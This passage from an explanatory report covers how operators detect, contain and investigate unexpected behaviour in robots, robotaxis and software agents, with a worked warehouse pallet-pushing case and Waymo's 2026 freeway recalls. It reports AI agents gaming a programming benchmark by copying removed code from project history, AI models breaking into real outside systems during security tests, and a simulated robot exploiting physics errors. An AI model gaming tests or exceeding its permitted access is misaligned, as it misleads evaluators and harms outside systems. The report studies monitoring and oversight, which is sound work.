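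It is harder to establish whether real fleets face a distribution like this, because nobody can list the causes they have not met. In *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that a power law, a standard form of heavy-tailed distribution, describes the variability of both human and automated driving well, especially at the extremes. This is direct evidence about how vehicles behave, but only indirect evidence about what causes their surprises. An operator can get more direct evidence about causes from its own records. If the number of new kinds of surprise per 10,000 hours hardly falls as the hours accumulate, there are many rare causes.

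Frequency is also a poor guide to harm. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* compares severe crashes to lottery jackpots. A sample of lottery results will probably contain no jackpot, even though the jackpot matters most. But *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) points out that a rare case need not be difficult, even if the system never met it during development, so a robot may handle most unfamiliar situations well. Pal and colleagues offer a version of their measure that weights each situation by its consequences, but to use it for unseen kinds, an operator would have to guess the consequences of events nobody has thought of. The figure of 0.6 new kinds per 10,000 hours therefore estimates how often the safety analysis will turn out to be incomplete, not how often accidents will happen.

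Follow-up searches can also bias the count. When the supervisor first saw a robot push a pallet, that kind of event had been seen once. The search through a fortnight of footage then found eleven more cases, which raised its count to twelve. If staff follow up every discovery like this, as they should, hardly any kind will remain in the "seen once" column, and the estimate will fall towards zero even though new kinds keep appearing. Cases found by a follow-up search belong in the investigation file, and the count should include only those found in routine review.

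No adjustment can account for surprises that routine review would never catch. The pallet-pushing added nothing to the surprise rate or the estimate of new kinds, however often it occurred, until the supervisor happened to look at that footage. Both figures cover only the gaps that the operator's present methods can reveal, so the true number of gaps is likely to be higher.

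## Finding unusual behaviour without naming it in advance

The supervisor found the pallet-pushing by luck. To depend less on luck, an operator can search the records for anything unusual and decide afterwards whether it matters. Oza and Stephens (2021), in *Data-Driven Safety*, describe how their team at NASA does this with airline data. An algorithm finds the statistical anomalies, and analysts remove those that represent known problems. Experts then sort the rest into previously unknown problems and false alarms.

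In the warehouse, the algorithm might compare each robot's shift with thousands of others, using motor current, speed and distance from nearby objects. Shifts with a failing battery or a blocked lane would stand out, but analysts would set them aside because the operator already has categories for both. Somebody who knows the robots would then watch footage of the shifts that remain, such as those with an unexplained rise in motor current beside the racks. If the analysts discard every shift with a "wheel slip" entry as a known maintenance problem, they may also discard shifts in which a robot was pushing against a rack.

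### Nine useful alerts among 209

False alarms can easily overwhelm the experts. Suppose the operator has records of 10,000 robot shifts, and 10 of them contain behaviour that matters for safety. The algorithm flags 9 of those 10 shifts and 2% of the other 9,990, which adds about 200 false alarms. The experts then have about 209 alerts to review, only 9 of which matter for safety. At 20 minutes per alert, the review takes about 70 hours.

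Even a perfect detection rate would add only one true alert. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.2% would help more, leaving 9 true alerts among about 29. But the usual way to cut it is to narrow the definition of "unusual", and Oza and Stephens warn that this raises the chance of missing real problems. If the stricter setting caught only 6 of the 10 shifts, the experts would finish their review in a day or so but never see the other 4.

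The importance of false alarms also depends on what an alert does. Seventy hours of review may be reasonable for finding nine problems. But if each alert stopped a robot in the middle of an aisle, the same algorithm would cause about 200 needless stops, some of which could create new hazards.

### Choosing which cases the experts see

Oza and Stephens propose using active learning to reduce the experts' work. Experts label only the cases that the algorithm selects as most useful for telling real problems from false alarms. A classifier trained on their labels then sorts later anomalies. In *Novel Active Learning Framework for Anomaly Detection in Aviation*, Memarzadeh, Matthews and colleagues tested such a system, SALAD, on 30,522 landing approaches. Each record covered 19 measurements over 160 seconds. About 67% of the approaches were normal, 23% had the wrong speed, 7% had the wrong descent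 path and 3% had late flaps.

SALAD learns from a few labelled approaches and many unlabelled ones. A neural network converts each approach into a point in an abstract space where approaches of the same class should lie close together. A classifier then estimates the probability that the approach belongs to each known class. Experts label a small batch, the system retrains, and the cycle repeats.

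The researchers compared four ways of choosing the batch. The first was random selection. The second picked the cases with the highest entropy, H = −Σ yᵢ log yᵢ, where yᵢ is the estimated probability of class i. With two classes, entropy is 0.69 when the classifier gives each a 50% chance and 0.06 when it gives one a 99% chance, so this method picks the cases the classifier is least certain about. The third, BALD, runs the classifier repeatedly with random parts of its network switched off and picks cases where the versions are confident but disagree. The fourth, the team's own method, groups the points into one more cluster than there are known classes. The extra cluster tends to collect the ambiguous approaches, and the method draws cases from it and from the other clusters in proportions that change as labels accumulate.

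When SALAD was given all four classes from the start, the clustering method reached 75% accuracy with 200 labels, or 0.8% of the training data, and passed 85% with 600. A second experiment was closer to real discovery. SALAD started with five normal approaches and five with the wrong speed, and with no indication that the other two classes, wrong descent path and late flaps, existed. Both clustering and BALD reached 60% accuracy on every class after 130 to 180 labels. Random selection needed about 420 labels to reach 60% on the wrong descent path and 460 on late flaps. BALD did best on the two hidden classes but never reached 75% on speed anomalies, which resemble normal approaches. Clustering reached 75% on them after about 310 labels.

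These results are encouraging, but the task was easier than the one an operator faces. The simulation supplied existing labels on request, whereas real experts are slow and sometimes disagree. The two hidden classes made up about 10% of the approaches, a hundred times the share of important shifts in the warehouse example. The simulated expert also recognised each hidden class on sight. A person who sees a robot nudge a pallet for the first time may well label it normal, so reviewers need a "don't know" option and somebody to follow up those answers.

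### Three kinds of runtime monitor

Searching old records finds a problem only after it has happened. A runtime monitor works while the machine is operating and can reject a doubtful output before the machine acts on it. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, sort these monitors into three kinds:

- An ODD monitor checks whether the system is inside its operational design domain.
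- An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor checks whether the input resembles the data that engineers used to train the model.
- An out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor looks for signs that the model's output is wrong, using its internal activity or the output itself.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) shows why monitoring the operational design domain (ODD) is not enough, using the example of a traffic-sign detector for European roads. An ODD monitor would catch a Chinese sign, because it is outside the ODD. It would not catch a rare European sign, which is inside the ODD, even though the model may not have learned that sign from the few training images that include it. A poor choice of training settings can also leave the model unable to recognise a particular sign, and an ODD monitor would miss that too.

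Dario and colleagues tried all three kinds of monitor on a model that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They trained the model on synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 others. The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and angles. The OOD monitor compared four simple properties of each image, such as brightness, with their range in the training images. The OMS monitor compared the model's internal values with those it produced during correct detections.

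The table gives the results as percentages of all test images, except in the last column, which follows from the others by division.

| Monitors in use | Wrong outputs rejected | Wrong outputs accepted | Correct outputs rejected | Errors among accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2 |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6 |
| OOD | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9 |
| OMS | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1 |
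| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7 |

Together, the monitors rejected nearly half of the model's errors. They also rejected correct outputs for 31.1% of the images. Dario and colleagues call this loss the availability cost and conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

In the last column, outputs that passed all three monitors were still wrong 17.7% of the time, only slightly below the 20.2% without monitors. Most of the reduction in accepted errors came from accepting fewer outputs, and the ODD and OOD monitors did little better than rejecting images at random. However, an ODD monitor also keeps the system within the conditions for which engineers have evidence of safety, even if the model works outside them.

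The OOD monitor was more useful when the researchers deliberately corrupted the images. With heavy noise, the model was wrong on 82% of images. The OMS monitor rejected very few of these. The OOD monitor rejected all of them, but only because it rejected every noisy image, including the 18% that the model got right.

### Unfamiliar input and wrong output

The OOD monitor's weak results on ordinary images fit an earlier argument in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022). A model can be right about unfamiliar input and wrong about familiar input, even though engineers often treat unfamiliar input as a stand-in for wrong output. In the landing experiment, for example, fog was unfamiliar, but at its middle level the model was still right on 74% of images, while the OOD monitor rejected 79%.

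To test the argument, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector. They could do this because they had built the test sets and knew which images were meant to be unfamiliar. They tested it on 27 datasets and two image-recognition networks. When the unfamiliar images showed objects for which the network had no class, the detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because the network also made mistakes on familiar images. It missed more when the unfamiliar images were blurred or brightened versions of ordinary ones, and it rejected many of these altered images that the network had classified correctly.

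Guérin and colleagues also point out that "unfamiliar" has no exact boundary. In one test, moderately brightening the images reduced a network's accuracy from 94% to 80%, and whether those images count as out-of-distribution is a matter of choice. They therefore recommend judging a monitor by how many of the model's errors it catches.

That recommendation suits a test set with known answers. It is harder to follow in a working warehouse, where nobody has written down the right answer for a pallet that sticks out a little. All three monitors might miss the pushing. The aisle and the pallet are familiar, and the robot may have located both correctly. An ODD monitor would help only if the ODD required clear lanes and the monitor could detect a ten-centimetre overhang.

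Researchers use the term "out-of-model-scope" in different ways. Guérin and colleagues call an input out of scope if the model gets it wrong. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) instead applies the term when the model's internal representation lacks the features its output normally depends on. Under this definition, a monitor could reject a correct output because those features were missing.

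### Comparing what different groups do

Another approach is to look for unusual actions instead of unusual inputs. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) built a tool that does this for software agents, which are AI programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer. They call the approach unsupervised monitoring because the tool does not need a description of misbehaviour. It picks out actions that are much more common in one group of logs than in others, and a person decides whether they are a problem. The groups might be different AI models doing the same tasks, or one model doing different tasks.

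Hodoscope first splits each log into single actions. A language model summarises each action in a few words and leaves out details such as file names, so that actions with the same purpose look alike. The tool then places the summaries on a two-dimensional map, with similar ones close together. At each point p on the map, it calculates

Δ(p) = density of this group's actions − average density of the other groups' actions.

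A high Δ marks an action that this group takes unusually often. To build a review list, Hodoscope gives each action a weight based on Δ and multiplies it by the distance to the nearest action already on the list. This keeps the reviewer from seeing the same behaviour many times in a row.

Zhong and colleagues measured reviewer effort as the number of actions a person would have to examine before reaching the first confirmed misbehaviour. In three tests, the averages were 1, 4 and 3 actions with Hodoscope, compared with 6, 91 and 29 with random selection. This measure only works if the logs contain misbehaviour. An operator with real logs doesn't know in advance whether they do, so the measure doesn't help them decide when to stop looking.

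The tool also found a previously unreported problem in Commit0, a programming test in which agents have to rewrite code that the organisers have removed from a project. The organisers had left the project's history in place, and some agents copied the original code from it. After the organisers closed this loophole, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 points each. An automated judge might have missed the problem. When the researchers showed a language model a similar action from another test, it labelled the action "a routine investigation step" until they gave it a report describing the loophole.

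A warehouse operator would have to change several things to use this method. Software agents act in separate, recorded steps, but a robot produces a continuous stream of positions and forces. The operator would need a rule for dividing this stream into actions, perhaps starting a new one whenever the robot touches something. The rule should use the raw force readings, not the bumper's collision signal.

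The summaries would also have to describe effects on the surroundings, such as "moved a pallet 12 centimetres while continuing along the route". This requires camera data, since the wheel sensors do not record where the pallet went. Hodoscope's summaries also guess at the purpose of each action. A robot operator should leave out this guess, because a summary such as "pushed the pallet to clear the lane" includes an explanation that nobody has yet established.

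Choosing the groups would be the hardest part. If every robot pushes pallets, comparing the robots won't reveal that behaviour. The operator could compare the fleet with its previous software release or with a similar warehouse, but would have to match the workloads, or the map would mostly show that one site is busier. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the method works poorly when all groups misbehave equally, and that a behaviour seen in only one run may not form a visible cluster. A single violent shove could go unnoticed, so the operator still needs fixed limits on force.

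*Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) describes a similar method for physical machines. It sorts robot and vehicle failures into recurring types without a preset list. But it starts from logs that already centre on a failure, so it might miss cases like the pallet-pushing robots, which delivered their goods.

### Failure detectors for learned robots

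Many newer robots use a learned policy, a neural network that turns camera images, and sometimes spoken or written instructions, into movements. Engineers cannot list all the ways such a policy might fail, so researchers have built detectors that learn what success looks like. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, trained such a detector only on successful runs. It scores how unusual each moment of a new run is and raises an alarm if the score crosses a limit that varies through the task. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, sets the limit so that only a chosen share of successful runs should cross it, provided new runs resemble the earlier ones.

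On physical robots, the best versions averaged about 74% balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left unflagged. The proviso about resemblance mattered. When the researchers changed the conditions, for instance by crumpling a towel the robot had to fold, limits set under the original conditions sometimes flagged most runs, including successful ones.

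Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, tried to reduce such false alarms with a detector that raises an alarm only if the robot's observations are unfamiliar and its policy's choice of next action is also uncertain. With one way of setting the limits, the detector caught 91% of failures but flagged 35% of successful runs. Stricter limits reduced false alarms to 16% of successful runs, but the detector then caught only 72% of failures.

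In the example of 10,000 shifts, a false-alarm rate of 35% would produce about 3,500 false alerts for 9 true ones. The rate in a warehouse would probably be lower, because the researchers deliberately included unfamiliar situations in their tests. Still, the 2% in the example looks optimistic for this kind of detector.

Another option is to train a detector on failures as well as successes. *SAFE* (2025) describes one that uses the policy's internal features to produce a single failure score. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) found that this detector's limits became unreliable when conditions changed. They added runs with distracting objects and runs with reworded instructions to the data used to train the detector and set its limits. On a physical robot with one policy, this raised the F1 score, which balances missed failures against false alarms, from 0.41 to 0.54.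 Flagging every run would have scored 0.73, because more than half of the runs failed. With another policy, the score rose from 0.75 to 0.81, slightly above the 0.77 for flagging every run.

Operators often have no access to a supplier's neural network. *ActProbe* (2026) may offer a way around this, because its detector uses the robot's movement commands and a description of the task. The detector predicted failures on a real robot in picking tasks that were not part of its training.

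A detector with access to the network can give a reason for its alarm. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, linked patterns inside a policy to concepts such as "gripper near the bowl" and "gripper closing next". Suppose a gripper closes short of a bowl. If the "closing next" pattern was active and the "near the bowl" pattern was not, the policy probably closed the gripper too early rather than misjudging where the bowl was. The researchers fixed the list of concepts in advance, so the detector can react to a new kind of failure but may be unable to name it.

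Combining detectors can still miss kinds of failure that nobody named in advance. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses one detector for erratic movement and another for lack of progress, but says these categories may not cover every failure. It also says that acting on an alarm from either detector can increase false alarms.

A more basic limitation of all these detectors is that they generally define failure as not completing the task. A robot that pushes a pallet aside and delivers its goods therefore counts as successful. If the successful runs used for training include pushes, the detector will learn that pushing is normal. An operator could partly correct this by also labelling runs by their side effects, such as whether the robot moved anything outside its order.

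### Reports from people nearby

People can notice side effects without any model. A forklift driver may find the same pallet out of place every morning when the robots' logs don't record it. Customers may notice damaged goods, and bystanders may see a machine block a path, as San Francisco's emergency crews did with robotaxis. Airlines collect reports from staff through aviation safety action programmes, and Oza and Stephens include these among the sources they want to analyse alongside flight data.

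A useful report needs little more than a time, a place and a description in the observer's own words. A form that makes people choose from a list of known problems would miss the problems nobody anticipated. With the time and place, an analyst can find the matching logs and footage and search for similar events. Staff should also be able to report a robot without being blamed for the delay or for where they left a pallet.

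Staff reports can also show how much an algorithm misses. If staff report 20 events that experts judge important, and the algorithm flagged the shifts in which 12 of them occurred, it missed 40% of them. This estimate applies only to the kinds of event that people notice and report. An aisle where robots work alone at night may produce no reports because nobody is there to make them.

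## Limiting exposure and preserving evidence before the cause is known

The supervisor has footage of twelve pushes but no explanation for them. Engineers may need weeks to find one, and meanwhile the robots are still moving among people and overwriting their old logs. The operator therefore has to protect people and preserve evidence within the first few hours, then decide how much of the fleet can keep working.

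### The first hours

People's safety comes before preserving evidence. If a pallet is blocking a fire exit, staff should move it at once, and photograph it first only if that takes a few seconds. They should also keep everyone out of the space behind any pallet a robot might push, and bring the robots involved to a safe stop. Stopping the robots is better than switching them off, because a robot that loses power may lose unsaved data.

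The operator should next copy the records. Suppose the warehouse cameras keep footage for fourteen days, so the supervisor could search only that far back. Footage of the earliest recorded push will be deleted tomorrow unless somebody saves it. The operator should suspend automatic deletion for the whole fleet, because investigators will want to compare the pushes with ordinary trips through the same aisles.

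The operator should then suspend software updates and non-urgent repairs, and record which software version, map, settings and parts each robot has. An overnight update that lowered the penalty for waiting might stop the pushing, and nobody would know whether it had removed the cause or only made the pushes rarer. If a safety fix cannot wait, the operator can install it on the robots in use and keep one unaltered robot out of service.

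Witnesses should describe what they saw soon afterwards, separately and in neutral words. "The robot got impatient and shoved the pallet" includes a motive that nobody observed. It is better to say "The robot slowed, touched the left corner and kept moving, and the pallet slid about ten centimetres", because investigators can check all of that against the footage.

The same contrast appears in accounts of an incident on 18 May 2026, when Waymo robotaxis drove into closed freeway lanes near San Francisco. The Washington Times (2026) quoted a passenger who said the car "started freaking out" as it approached a merge. Waymo told the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), that seven cars had driven between the cones marking a lane closure (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). That is a good neutral description, but Waymo also gave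 a cause in the same sentence, which it could do in June, after an investigation. A record made on the first day should keep any suspected cause in a separate field, so that later readers do not mistake it for something a witness saw.

### What a usable record contains

A usable record lets somebody who was not there work out what the machine sensed, what its software decided and what happened next. For the pallet-pushing, it would include:

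- the time and place of each push, the robot's identity, and any difference between the clocks in the robots, cameras and order scheduler
- raw sensor readings from before, during and after the push, including bumper forces too light to count as a collision
- how the software classed the pallet, which routes it considered and what cost it assigned to each
- the commands sent to the motors and the movement that followed
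- software versions, settings and recent repairs
- the pallet's weight, its position before and after, the state of the floor and who was nearby
- anything people did, such as restarting the robot or sending it an instruction
- the witnesses' accounts, and a note of who copied each file and when.

Clock differences can reverse the apparent order of events. If the scheduler's clock runs two seconds behind the robot's, an urgent order that arrived just after a push will seem to have come first, and investigators may mistake it for the cause of the push.

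Preserving a record of the software's decisions is as important as preserving the sensor readings. In the Tempe crash, for example, investigators could not have learned from sensor readings alone that the software kept changing how it classified the pedestrian.

### The ethical black box

Aircraft carry flight data recorders so that investigators have this kind of evidence after a crash. In 2017, Alan Winfield of the University of the West of England and Marina Jirotka of the University of Oxford proposed an equivalent for robots, called an ethical black box. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) sets out a draft open standard for it. The box is a device or software module that securely records a robot's sensor data, actuator data (what its motors and other moving parts do) and control decisions. It is meant for social robots, which interact with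 people, and for investigating near misses as well as accidents.

The word "ethical" partly reflects an interest in robots that choose between actions on ethical grounds. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) argues that the recorder should store the internal states of the software that makes such choices, because an investigator could then discover "exactly why" the robot made a wrong decision. That is a reasonable hope for software that compares a few options by explicit rules, such as the warehouse planner. A log of the scores the planner assigned to waiting and to squeezing past the pallet would be very informative. The hope is less reasonable for a large neural network, because investigators would still have to interpret thousands of recorded numbers with no obvious meaning.

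Winfield's group has tried the idea in a series of staged accidents. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes one in which volunteers acted out an accident involving a robotic frame that one of them wore on the upper body. Other volunteers, playing the investigators, interviewed the wearer and the witnesses, then considered the testimony alongside data from the black box. They had to establish what happened, why, and what changes would prevent it from happening again.

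The exercise shows how an investigation can combine witness accounts with the robot's log. Witnesses can describe a person's position, pain or surprise, which the robot may not sense, while the log contains commands that no witness could see. Because the accident was staged, somebody knows what was supposed to happen and can check the investigators' conclusions. But the exercise is weak evidence of how well a recorder would work after a real accident, with damaged equipment, missing data and witnesses who fear losing their jobs.

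### Choosing between two possible errors

Once the evidence is safe, the operator has to decide whether the fleet should continue, continue with restrictions or stop. Keeping a dangerous system running may injure someone permanently, whereas a warehouse can usually make up the work lost by halting a harmless one. But needless halts also do some lasting damage, because staff will soon stop reporting odd behaviour if every report shuts the building.

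Expected cost offers a way to compare the options while the cause is still unknown. Suppose the investigation will take a week, and let p be the probability that the pushing is dangerous. If it is, a week of normal operation carries a 5% chance of a serious accident, which the operator values at $12 million. The expected harm is then $600,000. The operator has four options:

- Continuing as normal costs nothing in lost work and leaves all of the expected harm.
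- Halving the robots' speed costs $15,000. Engineers guess that it would halve the harm, since a slow robot can still push a pallet across an exit.
- Fencing off one aisle costs $6,000. Ten of the twelve pushes happened there, because staff use it for pallets awaiting repair, so closing it to robots would leave about a sixth of the harm.
- Stopping the fleet costs $60,000 and removes the harm from pushing.

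The table adds the lost work to the expected harm for three values of p.

| Option | p = 1% | p = 10% | p = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | $6,000 | $60,000 | $360,000 |
| Halve the speed | $18,000 | $45,000 | $195,000 |
| Fence off the aisle | $7,000 | $16,000 | $66,000 |
| Stop | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |

If there is a 10% chance that the pushing is dangerous, continuing and stopping cost the same, and fencing off the aisle costs about a quarter as much. Continuing is cheapest only if the pushing is almost certainly harmless, and stopping only if it is more likely than not to be dangerous.

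More generally, a restriction that costs c and leaves a fraction r of the harm H has an expected cost of c + rpH. It is better than continuing when p is greater than c/((1 − r)H). If stopping costs S, the restriction is better than stopping when p is less than (S − c)/(rH). For the fenced aisle, the restriction is therefore the best of the three options when p is between 1.2% and 54%. Nobody can estimate p precisely on the first day, but this range is wide enough that an engineer who believes it is 5% and a safety manager who believes it is 40% can agree to close the aisle.

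The restriction works so well because the pushes are concentrated in one aisle. If they were spread evenly over twelve aisles, closing one would leave eleven-twelfths of the harm. At p = 10%, closing it would then cost $61,000, slightly more than either continuing or stopping. The operator should therefore check that the pushes are concentrated there, because more may have been recorded in that aisle only because it has the best cameras.

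All these figures are rough, and many people object to putting a price on injuries. The calculation only helps the operator decide what to do in the coming week. It does not establish that the remaining risk is acceptable, and the operator must still meet legal duties such as keeping fire exits clear. The operator also needs to repeat the calculation as evidence arrives. If new footage shows a robot pushing a pallet towards a person, p might rise above 54%, in which case the fleet should stop.

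### When stopping is hazardous

The table assumes that a stopped fleet harms nobody, which may be wrong. Orders still have to go out, so staff might drive forklifts through aisles where people are working. If that added $10,000 of expected harm, stopping would cost $70,000, and fencing off the aisle would be the better choice for any p up to 64%.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, a 2026 survey of robot safety, points out that an immediate stop can also be hazardous when a robot is balancing, carrying a load or touching something. For example, if a factory arm is holding a heavy casting by suction and an emergency stop cuts power to the pump, the casting falls unless something else maintains the suction. The survey recommends moving to whichever state is least risky for the task, which here would mean lowering the casting before switching off.

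A fleet can create a hazard by stopping all at once, even if each machine would be safe stopping alone. In December 2025, Waymo robotaxis stalled in San Francisco during a power cut. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* mentions the blackout as an earlier occasion when the company had to take its cars off the road. Other drivers can steer around one stationary car, but when a shared cause such as a power cut stops many cars together, they can block junctions just when traffic lights fail and emergency crews need to get through.

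Ordering a fleet to halt could cause an obstruction. It is usually safer to stop assigning new work, let each machine finish its task or set down its load, and send it to a parking place. An immediate halt makes sense when the next few seconds of movement are more dangerous than an obstruction.

### Robotaxis in closed freeway lanes

Several times in 2026, Waymo had to choose whether to continue, restrict or stop operations. According to the company's report to NHTSA, its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began meeting on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until the company had put in place "operational mitigations" meant to improve how the cars recognised and responded to closures.

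The seven entries near San Francisco followed on 18 May. This time the cars drove between cones instead of past ramp signs. The next day the committee again restricted freeway driving until the company could identify and address the root causes. On 8 June Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall, which the company filed with NHTSA on 17 June. It covered all 3,871 cars with the company's fifth-generation driving system that could use freeways without a driver. Waymo owned all the cars and the remedy was new software, so nobody had to return a car.

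Waymo gave two possible reasons for the entries. The software might fail to recognise a construction zone, or it might give too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The new version was supposed to correct both problems, and to slow the car if it detected that it might be in a construction zone. Waymo began installing it on 16 June, started returning to freeways on 25 June and finished the installation by 29 June.

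Waymo's cars kept entering closed lanes. Waymo's later recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On 6 November Waymo updated the software again to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes" (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Three days later, three more cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones.

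By then California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars in the state, was examining two other events. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates them to 5 and 6 November. In the first, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. In the second, on Interstate 280, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it.

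California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November. A spokesman told KQED that the driverless freeway operations were an "imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering zones where construction crews were working (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*). Waymo then restricted freeway driving in its other markets too, but its cars continued to use surface streets, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026).

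On 19 November Waymo filed a second freeway recall, covering 4,488 cars with fifth- and sixth-generation systems. Reuters reported in Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) that the company was still working on a remedy. At the end of the month, the only protection was to keep the cars off freeways.

Waymo said that the closed-lane events had caused no collisions or injuries and arose in unusual circumstances. In a statement that Potter quotes, it called them "largely isolated incidents", and it described the recalls to Gizmodo as standard steps in its approach to safety. The absence of injuries is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't address the DMV's concern about crews working in the closed zones. "Isolated" is harder to accept, because the two freeway recalls together list 24 entries, many of them in groups, with five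 on one day in April, seven on one day in May and three on one day in November.

We should expect such groups when every car runs the same software. If one driver misreads a row of cones, the next driver will probably read it correctly, but an identical robotaxi may well repeat the mistake. This is a reason to restrict small areas very quickly. If Waymo had closed that stretch of Route 101 to its fleet as soon as the first car entered, it might have kept the other two out, provided they were far enough behind. California has adopted a similar measure for emergencies. Officials can mark out an area that driverless cars must not enter and that any already inside must leave, under rules announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

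Keeping the cars off freeways narrowed their operational design domain (ODD). Such a restriction works before anyone understands the cause. A robotaxi that never uses a freeway can't enter a closed freeway lane, whether the fault lies in recognising cones or in ranking hazards. Waymo used the same approach in a separate recall over flooded roads. While it developed a remedy, it restricted the weather in which its cars could operate and updated their maps. NHTSA records that every affected car had both changes by 20 April.

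A narrower ODD has drawbacks. eWeek noted in June that rides avoiding the freeway could take longer. They also put the cars on city streets for more of each trip, among more pedestrians and cyclists, so the restriction may have shifted some of the risk instead of removing it. To judge whether the restriction reduced overall risk, Waymo would have to compare the danger of the freeway miles it gave up with that of the street miles that replaced them.

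The hardest decision was when to lift the restriction. In April, Waymo made its return to freeways conditional on putting mitigations in place, and in May on addressing the root causes. A company can believe it has met either condition without showing that the problem is gone. The DMV's order remains in force until Waymo demonstrates that its corrective action is effective, which requires evidence about how the cars behave. A short trial without incident would not be enough. The eight autumn entries fall in a period that began more than three months after the cars returned to freeways, so a July without incidents would have given Waymo very little evidence that the problem was gone.

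## Finding out why the system did it

The warehouse operator can look for the cause of the pushing once one aisle is closed to robots and the logs are saved. Investigators first describe the behaviour without attributing motives to the machine. They then list possible explanations, write down what each one predicts, and run the test on which the predictions differ most. They should write the predictions down before the test, because people can make almost any result fit an explanation they already like.

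### Describing the behaviour

It is hard to tell what caused the twelve pushes without comparing them with the occasions when a robot could have pushed and didn't. Suppose the saved footage shows robots passing an overhanging pallet 60 times and pushing it on 12 of those passes. Ten of the pushes happened in the aisle where staff leave pallets for repair, but so did 50 of the passes, so robots were no more likely to push there than elsewhere. The timing of the orders is a better clue. Robots working on a late order pushed on 11 of 15 passes. On the other 45 passes, they pushed once. Nine different robots pushed, so a defect in a single machine is unlikely.

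This pattern doesn't establish that lateness causes pushing. Late orders come at busy times, when batteries are lower and more people are around, and either of those might be the cause instead.

The comparison also depends on having found the relevant cases, and a search can miss some if it leaves out places where the behaviour could have occurred. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, searched its records for security tests in which a model had broken into real outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts that found three incidents. The scan left out a set of tests that also had internet access, and these contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

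A good description also separates the conditions that set off a behaviour from the weakness that made it possible. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) explains how ISO 21448 does this for road vehicles. Hazardous behaviour occurs when particular conditions in the scene, called triggering conditions, activate a gap in the specification or a limit in performance. Other conditions determine whether the behaviour hurts anyone. In the warehouse, the overhanging pallet is part of the triggering condition, and the weakness is still unknown. If a person were crouching behind the pallet, the push would injure them. Telling staff to stack pallets neatly would remove the trigger but leave the weakness in place.

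Czarnecki and Kuwajima add that a single momentary error is often harmless. A car that fails to detect an obstacle for an instant can brake harder afterwards, but it may crash if it keeps missing the obstacle. Investigators should therefore examine the whole approach to the pallet, not just the moment of contact.

### Explanations to consider

If a faulty sensor or mechanical part causes the behaviour, the behaviour should move with the part. For example, if a worn bumper causes the pushing, replacing it should stop the pushing, and fitting it to another robot should make that robot push. If a software change is responsible, the robot shouldn't push under the same conditions when it runs an earlier version.

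Unexpected behaviour can come from an interaction between parts that each work correctly. For example, the consultancy ML6 fitted larger, heavier hands to a Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid robot. The standard walking program still kept the robot balanced while its arms hung down, but the robot lost its balance when it raised them. The program worked with the original hands, and nothing was wrong with the new ones.

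A badly specified objective rewards something other than what its designers wanted. IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, gives the example of a simulated robot trained to throw a ball as far as possible. The robot may learn to exploit errors in the simulated physics, which raises its score without a throw that would work in reality. IAIFI blames such shortcuts largely on poor simulation, so this behaviour could also count as an artefact, something that happens only because of how the test is set up.

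Human input includes remote commands, restarts and movements that a machine copies. OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) records an injury during a test of a robot that can imitate people's movements in real time. Before looking for a fault, an investigator would want to compare the kick with a recording of any movement the robot was imitating.

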